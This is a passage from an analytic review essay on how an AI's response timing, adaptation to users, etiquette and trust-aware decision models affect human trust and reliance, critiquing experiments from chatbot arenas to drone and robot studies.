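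Chen and colleagues studied much larger numbers of people who were using chatbots by choice. On compar:IA, a visitor types one prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same prompt, the site chose at random whether to reuse that answer to save money or generate a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them and typically took 4.3 seconds to finish, while reused answers typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds.

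The faster answers won less often. When visitors chose a winner, reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points compared with a new answer to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received such votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. On average, a text won 57 per cent of its votes in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. Visitors were also more likely to call the same text superficial when it appeared all at once, and 7 percentage points more likely to call it incorrect.

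The reused answers were faster, but they also looked different because visitors couldn't watch the model write them, so this comparison can't show that people prefer slow answers. To isolate the effect of time, Chen and colleagues analyzed 324,029 conversations in which both answers appeared gradually. Some answers were slow only because the model's provider was busy that day, a delay unrelated to the visitor's question. Answers delayed this way were no more likely to win. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning for each doubling of the wait.

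Buell and Norton found a similar result in older experiments on simulated travel and dating websites. People valued a service more when they could watch it search for results, but once they could see the search, they tended to value it less the longer they waited. People seem to give credit for visible work, or perhaps they find text easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. Chen and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

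Long waits did make visitors less likely to continue talking to the chatbots. About 23 per cent of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where half the waits lasted more than 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. When congestion slowed a reply, the user was less likely to send another message.

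Voting for an answer shows preference and asking a second question shows continued use, but neither is a measure of trust. Someone who gives up after two minutes may believe the answer completely and simply have to leave. The accusations of error are the closest thing in these data to a judgement of trustworthiness, and they varied with how the text appeared.

How people interpret a delay also depends on what they expect. Tan and colleagues cite research in which unexpectedly fast or slow answers eroded users' confidence, and another study in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust during a pause. In a field experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, some customers had just learned to distrust a chatbot because it misunderstood them. When human agents then replied very fast, these customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot,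 and their messages became less positive.

### When the person has to act quickly

Delays are usually tolerable for a chatbot's user, but not for someone who is steering or searching in real time. Tan and colleagues cite a distinction between conversational tasks, which allow short pauses, and control tasks such as dragging an object across a screen, which need a response within about 200 milliseconds. In one experiment with interactive charts, adding half a second to each action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. Steering a robot from a distance is also a control task. If a lag makes the robot overshoot, its operator may trust it less because it performs worse, and explaining that requires no theory about effort.

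In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), seventeen operators wore virtual reality headsets and searched for targets from a simulated drone flying over dim countryside. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it and the operator had two and a half seconds to decide whether it was a target. The marker turned red if an AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. The operators knew that the AI could be wrong.

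The fast AI coloured the marker immediately and was right 78 per cent of the time. The slow AI took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time. When the advice was correct, operators were right on 87.1 per cent of trials with the fast AI and 90.3 per cent with the slow one. When the advice was wrong, they were right on 50.2 per cent with the fast AI and 61.1 per cent with the slow one.

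Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice produced "blind compliance", while slow advice gave operators time to form their own view and then notice the conflict. Their explanation for slow advice is plausible and fits Park's findings, but "blind compliance" is too strong. Operators who complied blindly would have been wrong every time the fast AI gave a false cue, and these operators were right about half the time.

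Speed and accuracy also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. If operators noticed that the slow AI was right more often and deferred to it more as a result, its false cues should have been harder to resist, and the experiment would understate the benefit of delay. Some operators using the slow AI may also have pressed the button before the marker changed colour. They would then have avoided the false advice without seeing it, so their responses wouldn't show whether they trusted the machine.

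Weighting each pair of accuracy figures by how often the AI was right gives a rough overall accuracy of 79 per cent with the fast AI and 87 per cent with the slow one. The fast AI alone would have achieved about the same accuracy as it did with operators, while the slow AI alone would have achieved 90 per cent. So operators resisted the slow AI's errors better but also failed to benefit from some of its correct advice, possibly because of the delay. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the drone's operators could tolerate the errors.

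Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by using a computer to combine the recorded decisions of operators who had worked separately. When the AI's advice was false, simulated teams of eight were right 74 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 100 per cent with the slow one. These results add less than they seem to. Pooling votes generally won't help much if each member is right only half the time, even if they make their mistakes independently. Also, an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would give only about 15 false cues in 150 trials, so the perfect score is based on very few cases.

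The description of the method is inconsistent as well. In one place the blocks of trials differ in which AI the operators used, and in another they differ in workload. Baker and colleagues asked operators how confident they were in their own decisions, but report no rating of trust in the AI. The experiment suggests that the timing of advice affects whether people follow it when it is wrong. It can't show that they trusted the fast AI more. (When a machine should interrupt someone is a further question, because the best moment may depend on what that person is doing.)

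### Could task difficulty reconcile the results?

Efendić and colleagues' theory might explain why other researchers found benefits from slowness. It predicts that people will give a machine credit for taking longer if they think the task is hard for it. Park used visual recognition, and Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of something easy for people and hard for algorithms. Thoughtful advice about a friend's career might seem hard for a machine too. But it is easy to decide that a task must have seemed hard after learning that slow answers did well on it.

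Efendić and colleagues tested this directly in two experiments, Studies 4a and 4b, with 100 people in each. Participants read predictions about a student's success or an employee's absences, which, as before, came quickly or slowly from a colleague or an algorithm. Nine or ten pieces of information about the person were available in the easy cases, and only one or two in the difficult ones.

In both experiments, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones when the case was difficult (*dz* of 0.25 and 0.35). When the case was easy, they judged slow predictions to be less accurate in Study 4a, but speed made no difference in Study 4b. People were also more willing to use slow predictions in difficult cases, but speed did not affect their willingness in easy ones. So there is decent evidence that people view slow predictions more favorably in difficult cases, but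 much weaker evidence that they view them less favorably in easy ones.

Efendić and colleagues had expected the difficulty of a prediction to matter more than whether a person or an algorithm made it. In both experiments, however, speed affected judgments of the colleague and the algorithm differently. Slowness helped the colleague but had no significant overall effect for the algorithm. Only about 50 people judged the algorithm in each experiment, so a small effect would have been easy to miss. Participants may also have thought that even a "very difficult" prediction was easier for a computer than for a person.

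Another problem is that these experiments made the task difficult by taking information away. That makes any prediction less certain, but it also gives an algorithm less to process, so it isn't obvious why a long pause should help. A better test would compare tasks that people believe require different amounts of work from a machine, such as adding a column of figures and interpreting a blurred scan.

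Some other results fit the theory poorly. In a supplementary experiment by Efendić and colleagues that varied expertise, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate from both humans and algorithms of average expertise, though the task was still prediction. Lebedeva and colleagues found the same benefit of slowness in tasks that call for quick thinking and tasks that call for effortful thinking. Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of delay on ratings differed between creative and advisory tasks. Neither of these last two comparisons is a clean test, because a task that takes a person a lot of thought may be trivial for a computer. But if difficulty were the main reason the studies' results differ, these comparisons might have shown some effect of it.

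Whether people read about a delay or sat through it seems at least as promising an explanation. The clearest evidence that people judge slow algorithms more harshly comes from studies where they only read about the delay, while Park, Lebedeva and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all found some benefit when people had to wait. Only a real wait gives people time to think. This can't be the whole explanation either, since chatbot users in Chen and colleagues' data also waited and did not rate slower answers more favorably.

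No study here varies both the real waiting time and how hard people think the task is for the machine. An experiment could do this while giving everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice, asking how much they trust the machine and recording which advice they follow. If waiting affects people by making the machine look diligent, they should follow more of its advice, good and bad, at least on tasks that seem hard for it. If waiting affects them by giving them time to check the advice, they should follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, and the effect should disappear when they have nothing to check the advice against.

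## Do people trust a machine more when it adapts to them?

A machine that adapts may treat two people differently, or treat the same person differently from one minute to the next. Researchers have studied machines that adapt to how busy people are, what they value, and what they are doing when the machine has something to tell them. On the whole, people have trusted these machines at least as much as ones that don't adapt, and sometimes much more. It is less clear that the adaptation was the reason.

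### When should a machine offer help?

Adaptive automation takes over tasks, or hands them back, while the work is under way. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) compares it to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep a room near its target. A robot could measure its partner's workload and step in to keep it moderate. People with too little to do get bored and stop paying attention, so a good system sometimes has to give work back.

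Workload is much harder to measure than temperature. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, describe several ways to determine when a system should switch. The simplest is to wait for a particular event, such as an enemy aircraft appearing, but this ignores how well the operator is coping. A system can also respond to a drop in the operator's performance, or use a model of how people usually behave in that situation. It can also use physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rate and brain activity, which have the advantage of changing even when the operator is thinking hard but not touching the controls.

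Bailey and colleagues used brain activity to switch a joystick tracking task between manual and automatic. A computer converted electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) into an index of engagement, 20β/(α + θ), where the letters stand for the strength of the signal in the beta, alpha and theta frequency bands. It updated the index every two seconds, using 20 seconds of recording. For half of the 40 students, their own brain signals controlled the switching. Each of the others received a schedule of switches copied from a student in the first group.

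This design isolates the effect of adaptation because both groups had the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but the switches followed participants' own brain activity in only one group. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. However, students prone to complacency about automation had a better grasp of what was going on when the switches followed their own brain activity.

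An experiment by Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman (2011) did find an effect on trust. According to the summary in ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding* collection, participants supervised several unmanned air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission with no automatic help, constant help, or help that depended on how demanding the task was. They reported more trust, more self-confidence and less workload with the adaptive help than in either other condition. But the help adapted to the demands of the task, not to the individual. People who have help only part of the time may also see fewer of its mistakes, which could by itself raise their trust.

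Adapting to the individual is still difficult. People's bodies react differently to the same workload, so a heart rate that indicates strain in one pilot may be normal for another. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* applies adaptive automation to realistic air traffic control, so the method has been used beyond joystick tasks with students. However, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, note that few researchers have tested whether changes in a person's workload, fatigue or trust predict how well that person will cope when automation fails. A machine would need such predictions to step in before performance suffers.

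### Who should make the switch?

A machine that detects an overloaded operator could take over a task or only offer to. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* notes that the authority to make such a change can belong to the person, the computer, or both, with each making suggestions for the other to approve. Researchers often call a system "adaptable" rather than "adaptive" if only the person can make the change.

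*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) compared automation that takes over tasks with automation that suggests handing them over. In a simulator, 24 US Army aviators had to put out warning lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at once. The researchers judged that measuring workload from the body in real time was not yet practical, so their software estimated it from the combination of tasks on the screen. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the automation either took over a task (a forced handover) or turned a switch red to suggest that the operator hand it over (a voluntary handover). When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the automation either gave a task back or suggested that the operator reclaim it. In half the sessions, a panel also showed the operators the workload estimate and the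 limits.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that people trust automation more when handovers are voluntary. Their evidence comes mostly from eye tracking, in which they counted looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. On average, operators spent about 26 per cent of their looking time on the automated fuel task with forced handovers and 13 per cent with voluntary ones. This was the only one of seven trust measures to differ significantly on its own after correction for multiple tests. In the questionnaire, operators rated the automation's performance at 3.95 out of 7 with forced handovers and 4.19 with voluntary ones, a difference too small to be reliable. Their ratings of how well they understood the automation were almost identical.

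The eye-tracking result has another possible explanation. Operators who had a choice could hand over the tasks they were happy to stop watching and keep the rest, so operators without a choice might have looked at the automated tasks more even if they trusted the automation just as much. The experiment also can't show whether adaptation raised trust, because every version of the system adapted.

Apart from any effect on trust, the aviators averaged about 69 out of 100 on the radio task when handovers were voluntary, compared with 44 when they were forced. They also answered questions about the state of the simulation more accurately, although one question was about which tasks the automation had been doing, which is easier to answer if you made the handovers yourself.

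Having a choice can also be a burden. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, half the students could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds, while for the others the automation followed a copied schedule. Those with the button managed resources worse and reported a higher workload. Perhaps the results differed because the aviators got a suggestion when they were busy, whereas the students had to remember to ask for help when they had the least attention to spare.

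Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011), in *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, found something similar with 60 people running a simulated industrial process. Some could choose the level of automation freely, some could choose but also received prompts, and some had to choose. Having to choose worked marginally better than the other two. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports that people identified fewer targets when they did everything manually than when a machine acted with their consent or acted unless they vetoed it. These findings make a decent case for a machine that initiates actions but lets the person refuse them, though the evidence is more about performance than trust.

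With enough practice, people may trust a machine about as much whether it adapts by itself or they adjust it. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm. In one group, the robot slowed down automatically as people came closer. A second group set its speed with buttons, and a third worked with a robot that always moved at the same speed. Trust rose during the experiment and ended up similar in all three groups. People with the automatic robot felt more absorbed in the work and felt that the workplace suited them better, while people with the buttons felt more autonomous but found the task more demanding.

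Only six people used the automatic robot, so this experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Earlier studies cited by Berretta and colleagues did find that people trusted a robot more when it adapted, including one in which the robot moved out of the person's way.

### Robots that learn what a user wants

A person who can cope with the workload may still want something different from what the machine recommends. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this in a simulated search for gunmen in a town. Before the participant entered each of 40 buildings, a drone reported the chance of a threat and an artificial adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, but without it the participant's soldier lost health if a gunman was inside. There was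 no correct way to weigh health against time, so sensible people could want different advice.

The adviser represented a person's priorities with a single number, *w*, between 0 and 1:

value of an outcome = −*w* × (health lost) − (1 − *w*) × (time lost)

Someone with a *w* of 0.9 cares mostly about health, while someone with a *w* of 0.2 cares mostly about saving time. The adviser started with a probability for each possible value of *w* and updated these probabilities each time the person followed or ignored a recommendation. It also had to account for the possibility that people followed its advice only because they trusted it.

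In a simplified example, the adviser considers two guesses about a person. Either the person is cautious and, if left alone, would enter a certain building unprotected 20 per cent of the time, or the person is hasty and would do so 80 per cent of the time. The adviser recommends going in unprotected and assumes that the person will simply take its word half the time. A cautious person should then go in unprotected 60 per cent of the time, and a hasty one 90 per cent. If the person calls for the armoured robot instead, the odds shift four to one towards "cautious" (40 per cent against 10). If the person goes in, the odds shift only three to two towards "hasty". Refusal is more informative because a person who agrees might just be trusting the adviser.

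Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the adviser. The first had fixed priorities and assumed that the person shared them. The second learned the person's priorities and used them to predict what the person would do, but still based its advice on its own. The third learned the person's priorities and adopted them. Every participant did a 40-building mission with each version. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the two learning versions started with a good estimate of what people generally want, based on earlier data from similar participants. In the second, with 24 students, they started with no information.

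| | Fixed priorities | Learned, did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Good initial guess** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| **No initial information** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
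| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

When the adviser had no good initial guess of a person's priorities, adopting those priorities made a large difference. Participants trusted the adviser more when it did this, followed it more often and found it less frustrating to work with. Learning about participants without changing the advice had almost no effect.

When the initial guess was good, however, learning did not raise trust. The adviser with fixed priorities earned more trust in the first experiment (0.73) than the best learner did in the second (0.65). This comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that people want a machine whose priorities match theirs and don't much mind whether it learned them or started with them. If so, adaptation is mainly a way to correct a bad match. That is still valuable outside the laboratory, where users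 are usually more varied than students at one university.

The number of times people followed the advice is a slightly misleading measure of reliance here, because an adviser that has learned to recommend what people would have done anyway will often match their choices even if they ignore it. The trust ratings don't have this problem. Whether the extra trust was deserved is harder to say. The advice should have been better by the participants' own priorities, but the teams' scores, which Bhat and Shi weighted by those priorities, rose only from 45.9 to 51.6, which was not a significant improvement.

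*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that shared values are important for trust when the overall level of risk is high. This makes sense, because in a town with almost no gunmen, a cautious adviser and a hasty one would both usually say to go straight in.

It isn't always good for a machine to adopt its user's priorities. Bhat and Shi give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against long-term health. A patient who hated pain might trust a robot that fully adopted their priorities, but the robot might do little for their health.

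A similar problem arises when an automated car chooses how hard to brake and how much space to leave. The car could copy its owner's driving style exactly and still make them nervous. A driver who brakes late knows that they have seen the lorry ahead and can feel the brakes respond. As a passenger, the same person can't be sure that the car has detected the lorry, and may want it to brake much earlier than they would. The adviser in the search task avoided this problem by learning from how people responded to its advice, rather than from how they would behave without it.

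A style that makes drivers nervous could lead to disuse, a risk Kraus describes in *The more you know* (2019). A comfortable style could encourage overtrust if people take comfort as evidence of competence. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (2005), Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh were already concerned about complacency with aids such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

### Advice at the wrong moment

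Machines can also adapt the timing of their messages. In 2000, Christopher Miller complained that adaptive software too often "behaved like little children", interrupting people's work to show off what it could do and carrying on long after this had stopped being useful. He proposed that designers think about etiquette, including for machines with no face or voice.

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) tested the idea on a flight simulator. The 16 participants, some of them pilots, steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while watching for engine faults with the help of an automated assistant. The assistant might display a message that an engine's pressure was approaching the yellow zone, that the operator should check this against the exhaust temperature, and that the engine might have flamed out.

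When the assistant had good etiquette, it gave a five-second warning before offering advice, gave no advice if the operator was already making the check it was about to suggest, and waited for the operator to finish one check before suggesting another. When it had poor etiquette, it gave advice without warning, told operators to do what they were already doing, and urged them on to the next check before they had finished. Parasuraman and Miller tested each kind of etiquette at two levels of reliability, with the assistant right about either six or eight faults out of ten.

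As expected, people diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable assistant (*p* < 0.01). They also diagnosed more with the polite assistant than with the rude one (*p* < 0.05), at both levels of reliability. They did about as well with a polite assistant that was right 60 per cent of the time as with a rude one that was right 80 per cent of the time. Their ratings of trust also rose with both reliability and politeness, and were highest when the assistant was both reliable and polite.

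In interviews, participants complained about the rude assistant much as they might about a colleague. One said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me". Others said that the polite version came on only when they needed it.

Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, which they describe as a study of etiquette, is one of the more direct tests of responsivity. The polite assistant took account of what the operator was doing and withheld advice that would have been redundant, but it didn't say "please" more often than the rude one. This probably explains why it improved diagnosis as well as trust, since an operator checking one instrument can lose track if told to check another.

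Any interruption might have had this effect, not just one that ignored what the person was doing. To check, Parasuraman and Miller gave another four people general reminders, such as not to forget about the engines. Some reminders came without warning. Others came after a warning and were withheld if the person was busy diagnosing a fault. This time, the intrusive reminders did not significantly affect diagnosis or trust. Parasuraman and Miller think that people can easily ignore a general reminder, whereas a redundant instruction feels like being told to hurry up. This is plausible, but with only four people, the test could easily have missed a real effect of interruption.

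The main experiment was small too, and Parasuraman and Miller call the results preliminary. The two styles differed in several ways, so the benefit might have come mostly from the five-second warning, or from the assistant's silence when people were already doing the right thing.

A more recent experiment from Clemson University, catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), used the same two levels of reliability, 60 and 80 per cent. It found, however, that bad etiquette could increase people's reliance on the automation and their automation bias, which is the tendency to go along with a machine instead of using their own judgement. This extra reliance improved performance when the automation was at its most capable. But bad etiquette also increased people's workload and made them less confident in themselves.

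These results don't necessarily contradict Parasuraman and Miller's. People might give in to a nagging machine without thinking better of the machine, particularly if it has also made them doubt their own ability. If so, designers who measured only how often people followed the advice would conclude that rudeness works. The Clemson study also found that etiquette influenced performance and confidence more when the task seemed less critical, so the effect may be weaker in real cockpits.

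*Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) tested the rule about redundant advice separately. One version of the system directed people's attention to whatever the task required. A more conservative version did so only if it estimated that they weren't already paying attention to it. The researchers expected the conservative version to produce the best performance, but it didn't. People did trust the system more when it adapted its support to their needs, especially if they were highly competent. Competent people are presumably prompted most often to look at something they are already looking at.

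Good timing means speaking up when necessary as well as avoiding interruptions. When the *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had frayed, the autopilot switched to a cruder method of navigation without making this obvious. Parasuraman and Miller point out that the crew would have expected a human navigator to tell them, and so took silence to mean that all was well. Chiou and Lee likewise want a responsive machine to notice when a person has missed an important signal, and then to act or alert them. The rule that made the engine assistant polite would also have helped the ship's crew, provided that the system could tell that nobody on the bridge was checking the position by other means.

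### Does adapting make a machine too unpredictable?

People also trust machines because they know what to expect from them, so a machine that keeps changing might lose as much trust by being less predictable as it gains by fitting the person better. Bhat and Shi use this to explain an odd result in their first experiment. When the adviser already had a good estimate of people's priorities, participants said they were less willing to rely on the version that adapted (3.70 out of 7) than on the one with fixed priorities (4.34). Adapting could hardly have improved the advice, so perhaps participants noticed only that the adaptive version was less consistent.

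That may be right, but it is not much evidence for the objection. Bhat and Shi did not report how predictable people found the adviser. Participants followed both versions equally often, 36 times out of 40, and their trust ratings did not differ reliably. The researchers also compared the three versions on several measures, and this was the only significant difference in that experiment, so it could be due to chance.

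People who raise this objection also tend to confuse change with unpredictability. The gearbox robot changed speed constantly, but people could learn within minutes that it slowed down as they approached. In the search task, people saw only the recommendations and had to guess at any rule behind them. Adaptation like the robot's shouldn't make a machine much harder to predict, and might make it easier to work beside.

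The aviators' experiment partly tests whether unpredictability is what makes people distrust a machine that takes over tasks. If it is, the panel showing the workload estimate should have increased trust, because operators could watch the estimate approach the limit. Operators with the panel scored much higher on questions about what would happen next, averaging about 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.29 without it. (The discussion by Vogl and colleagues describes this result the other way round, but these are the averages they report.) Yet the panel did not reliably increase trust. Operators who had the panel but no say over handovers scored highest on the questions about what would happen next (0.72), and also spent the largest share of their looking time on the automated fuel task (33 per cent).

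This suggests that foreseeing a change doesn't help much if you can't prevent it. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the questions concerned events other than handovers, such as when the next workload rating was due, and looking at a task is a doubtful measure of distrust.

The copied schedules in the EEG experiments could provide a better test. Researchers could give people a schedule of changes based on their own state or copied from somebody else, and in each case either announce the changes in advance or not. If people mainly want predictability, they should trust an announced schedule that doesn't fit them more than an unannounced one that does.

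Adaptation can also raise one part of trust and lower another. Berretta and colleagues describe a study by Munzer and colleagues (2017) in which a robot either waited for instructions or learned from the previous round what its partner would want next and acted without waiting. People found the robot that acted without waiting more helpful, but they were also more afraid of it. Berretta and colleagues think the work may have flowed better because the robot took the initiative, while the person had less control over what it did.

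## What happens when a machine tracks the operator's trust and acts on it?

Besides workload and preferences, a machine can adapt to how much its operator trusts it. If the operator keeps overriding a machine that works well, it might give more explanation or start with easier tasks. It might also warn an operator who follows it too readily when it performs poorly. These machines, which engineers call trust-aware, have improved decisions or teamwork in most experiments, but few researchers have checked whether people's trust became more accurate. The same methods could let a machine steer people towards goals they don't share.

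### How the loop works

A trust-aware system estimates the operator's trust from their behavior, such as whether they follow or reject a recommendation. It chooses its next action partly based on that estimate, then uses the operator's response to revise the estimate.

Many designers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A decision process is a situation that changes step by step, depending partly on what the machine does. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state and the action taken, not on earlier steps. "Partially observable" means that part of the current state, here the operator's trust, is hidden from the machine.

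The states in such a model might be "high trust" and "low trust". The actions are the machine's options, such as giving a short recommendation or a detailed one. The observations are what the machine can detect, such as whether the operator complied. The reward is a score for each outcome, and the machine chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward over the task. Designers also need to know how likely each observation is in each state and how likely the operator is to move from one state to another, which they usually estimate from an earlier experiment.

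In an invented example, a robot starts with a 0.6 chance that its operator has high trust. Operators with high trust follow its advice 90 per cent of the time, and operators with low trust follow it 40 per cent of the time. If this operator follows the advice, the chance of high trust becomes

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77

If the operator rejects the advice, it becomes

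(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2

The machine's estimate of an operator's trust changes more when the operator rejects advice than when the operator follows it. This is because operators with low trust reject advice six times as often as those with high trust, while operators with high trust follow it only 2.25 times as often as those with low trust.

Trust can also change after the observation. Suppose the operator follows the advice and it turns out to be wrong. If a mistake like this turns high trust into low trust 30 per cent of the time, and never turns low trust into high trust, the estimate falls from 0.77 to about 0.54. The robot then uses the new estimate to choose its next action.

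Busy people may comply with a machine without trusting it, so a robot that relied on this calculation could misclassify exhaustion as trust and estimate that its operator needed less help.

### Starting with the plastic bottles

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP to plan how a robot arm should clear a table with a person. The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earned one point if the robot cleared a bottle, two for the can and three for the glass. It lost four points if the robot dropped the can and nine if it dropped the glass, and stepping in earned nothing. With these scores, letting the robot take the glass makes sense only if its chance of success is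 above 75 per cent.

In the experiments, the robot never dropped anything, but participants didn't know in advance that it wouldn't. One version of the robot ignored trust and reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most. The trust-aware version started with the bottles, which people let it take even when they didn't trust it much, and left the glass until last. In an online experiment where 201 people watched videos of the robot, participants stepped in to take the glass 31 per cent less often with the trust-aware version. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants did so 71 per cent less often. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

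However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the robot take the glass at the start were especially impressed. The trust-aware robot had an advantage because people already trusted it by the time it reached for the fragile objects. Their extra reliance was justified, since this robot could safely carry everything on the table.

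### How much information should the machine show?

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that adjusted how much information it gave people. As in Bhat and Shi's experiments on preferences, participants searched buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds recovering if they met a gunman. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing how much danger it had sensed, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

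The model had two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. It estimated trust from whether people complied and workload from how long they took to decide. Akash and colleagues fitted the probabilities to data from 196 people who had used all three levels of transparency. In most situations, high transparency, which gave people the most information, was the level most likely to move someone from high trust to low, since it helped them notice when the robot was wrong.

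The system's reward combined the quality of people's decisions with their speed:

reward = *ζ* × (decision reward) + (1 − *ζ*) × (speed reward)

Both rewards are negative and represent seconds lost. When *ζ* was 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images because people took too long to study them. When *ζ* was 0.91 or 0.95, the system showed the images to people who very probably had high trust, so that they would check the evidence before following the robot.

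Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive versions with another 197 people. On both decision quality and speed, these versions fell between constant low and constant high transparency. With *ζ* at 0.91, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The adaptive system let designers choose a compromise between quality and speed, but it didn't beat the best fixed setting on either. The study didn't include a system that switched between levels at random, which might also have fallen in between.

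The task itself penalised high trust. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was a 30 per cent chance it was wrong, so light armour added an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who saw only the recommendation would have done best to ignore it and always wear heavy armour. This helps explain why people made the best decisions when they could see the thermal images.

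Akash and colleagues inferred trust from compliance and never asked people how much they trusted the robot. In the fitted model, people with high trust complied about 98 per cent of the time and people with low trust refused more than 99 per cent of the time, so having "high trust" means almost the same thing as being about to comply. The experiment shows that a machine can manage the trade-off between good and fast decisions, but not that the machine improved people's trust or made it better calibrated.

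### A robot that asks for help

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. Before each attempt, the robot could ask the supervisor to take over with a joystick. If it didn't ask, the supervisor could let it try or interrupt it. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when its path was clear and 75 per cent when there were obstacles. A success earned three points, a failure lost four, a request for help earned one, and an interruption earned nothing.

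The researchers fitted a model of trust to the behaviour of 33 students and used it to compute when the robot should ask for help. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about hard ones unless the probability that the supervisor has high trust is above about 0.73.

The robot's threshold of 0.73 is the chance of high trust at which asking and not asking earn the same average number of points. Asking was always worth 1 point. If the supervisor let the robot try for a hard object, it earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. In the fitted model, supervisors let it try 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low, so not asking was worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. The full model could also give up points now to build trust for later, but it seems to have done very little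 of this. Mostly it avoided attempts the supervisor was likely to interrupt.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared this robot with one that never asked for help. They analysed data from 18 people, each of whom supervised both robots. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Average trust on a questionnaire was 44 before the experiment, 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after the other. This is one of the few studies of trust-aware machines to find improvements in both performance and reported trust.

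But the comparison robot never asked for help. A fairer comparison would include a robot that asked as often as the trust-aware one, but at random. The researchers estimated that never asking was worth only 1.02 points per hard object, barely more than the 1 point for always asking. On the questionnaire, participants also rated how often the robot would be "unresponsive", provide feedback and communicate with people. A robot that asks for help could easily score better on these items even if it asked at the wrong times.

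The gap in scores is also larger than the model predicts. Based on the fitted averages, the robot that never asked should have scored about 76. Even if supervisors had never interrupted, the robot should have averaged only about 81, unless they could tell which attempts would fail, so some of the 15-point difference was probably luck.

It is also uncertain whether asking for help builds trust. In the model, the estimated chance that a request about a hard object would turn low trust into high was 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate for successfully collecting a hard object was 0.64, with an uncertainty of 0.27.

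In the first experiment, participants also rated their trust and their reliance from 0 to 10 after each shelf. The researchers fitted a line to the median ratings:

reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27

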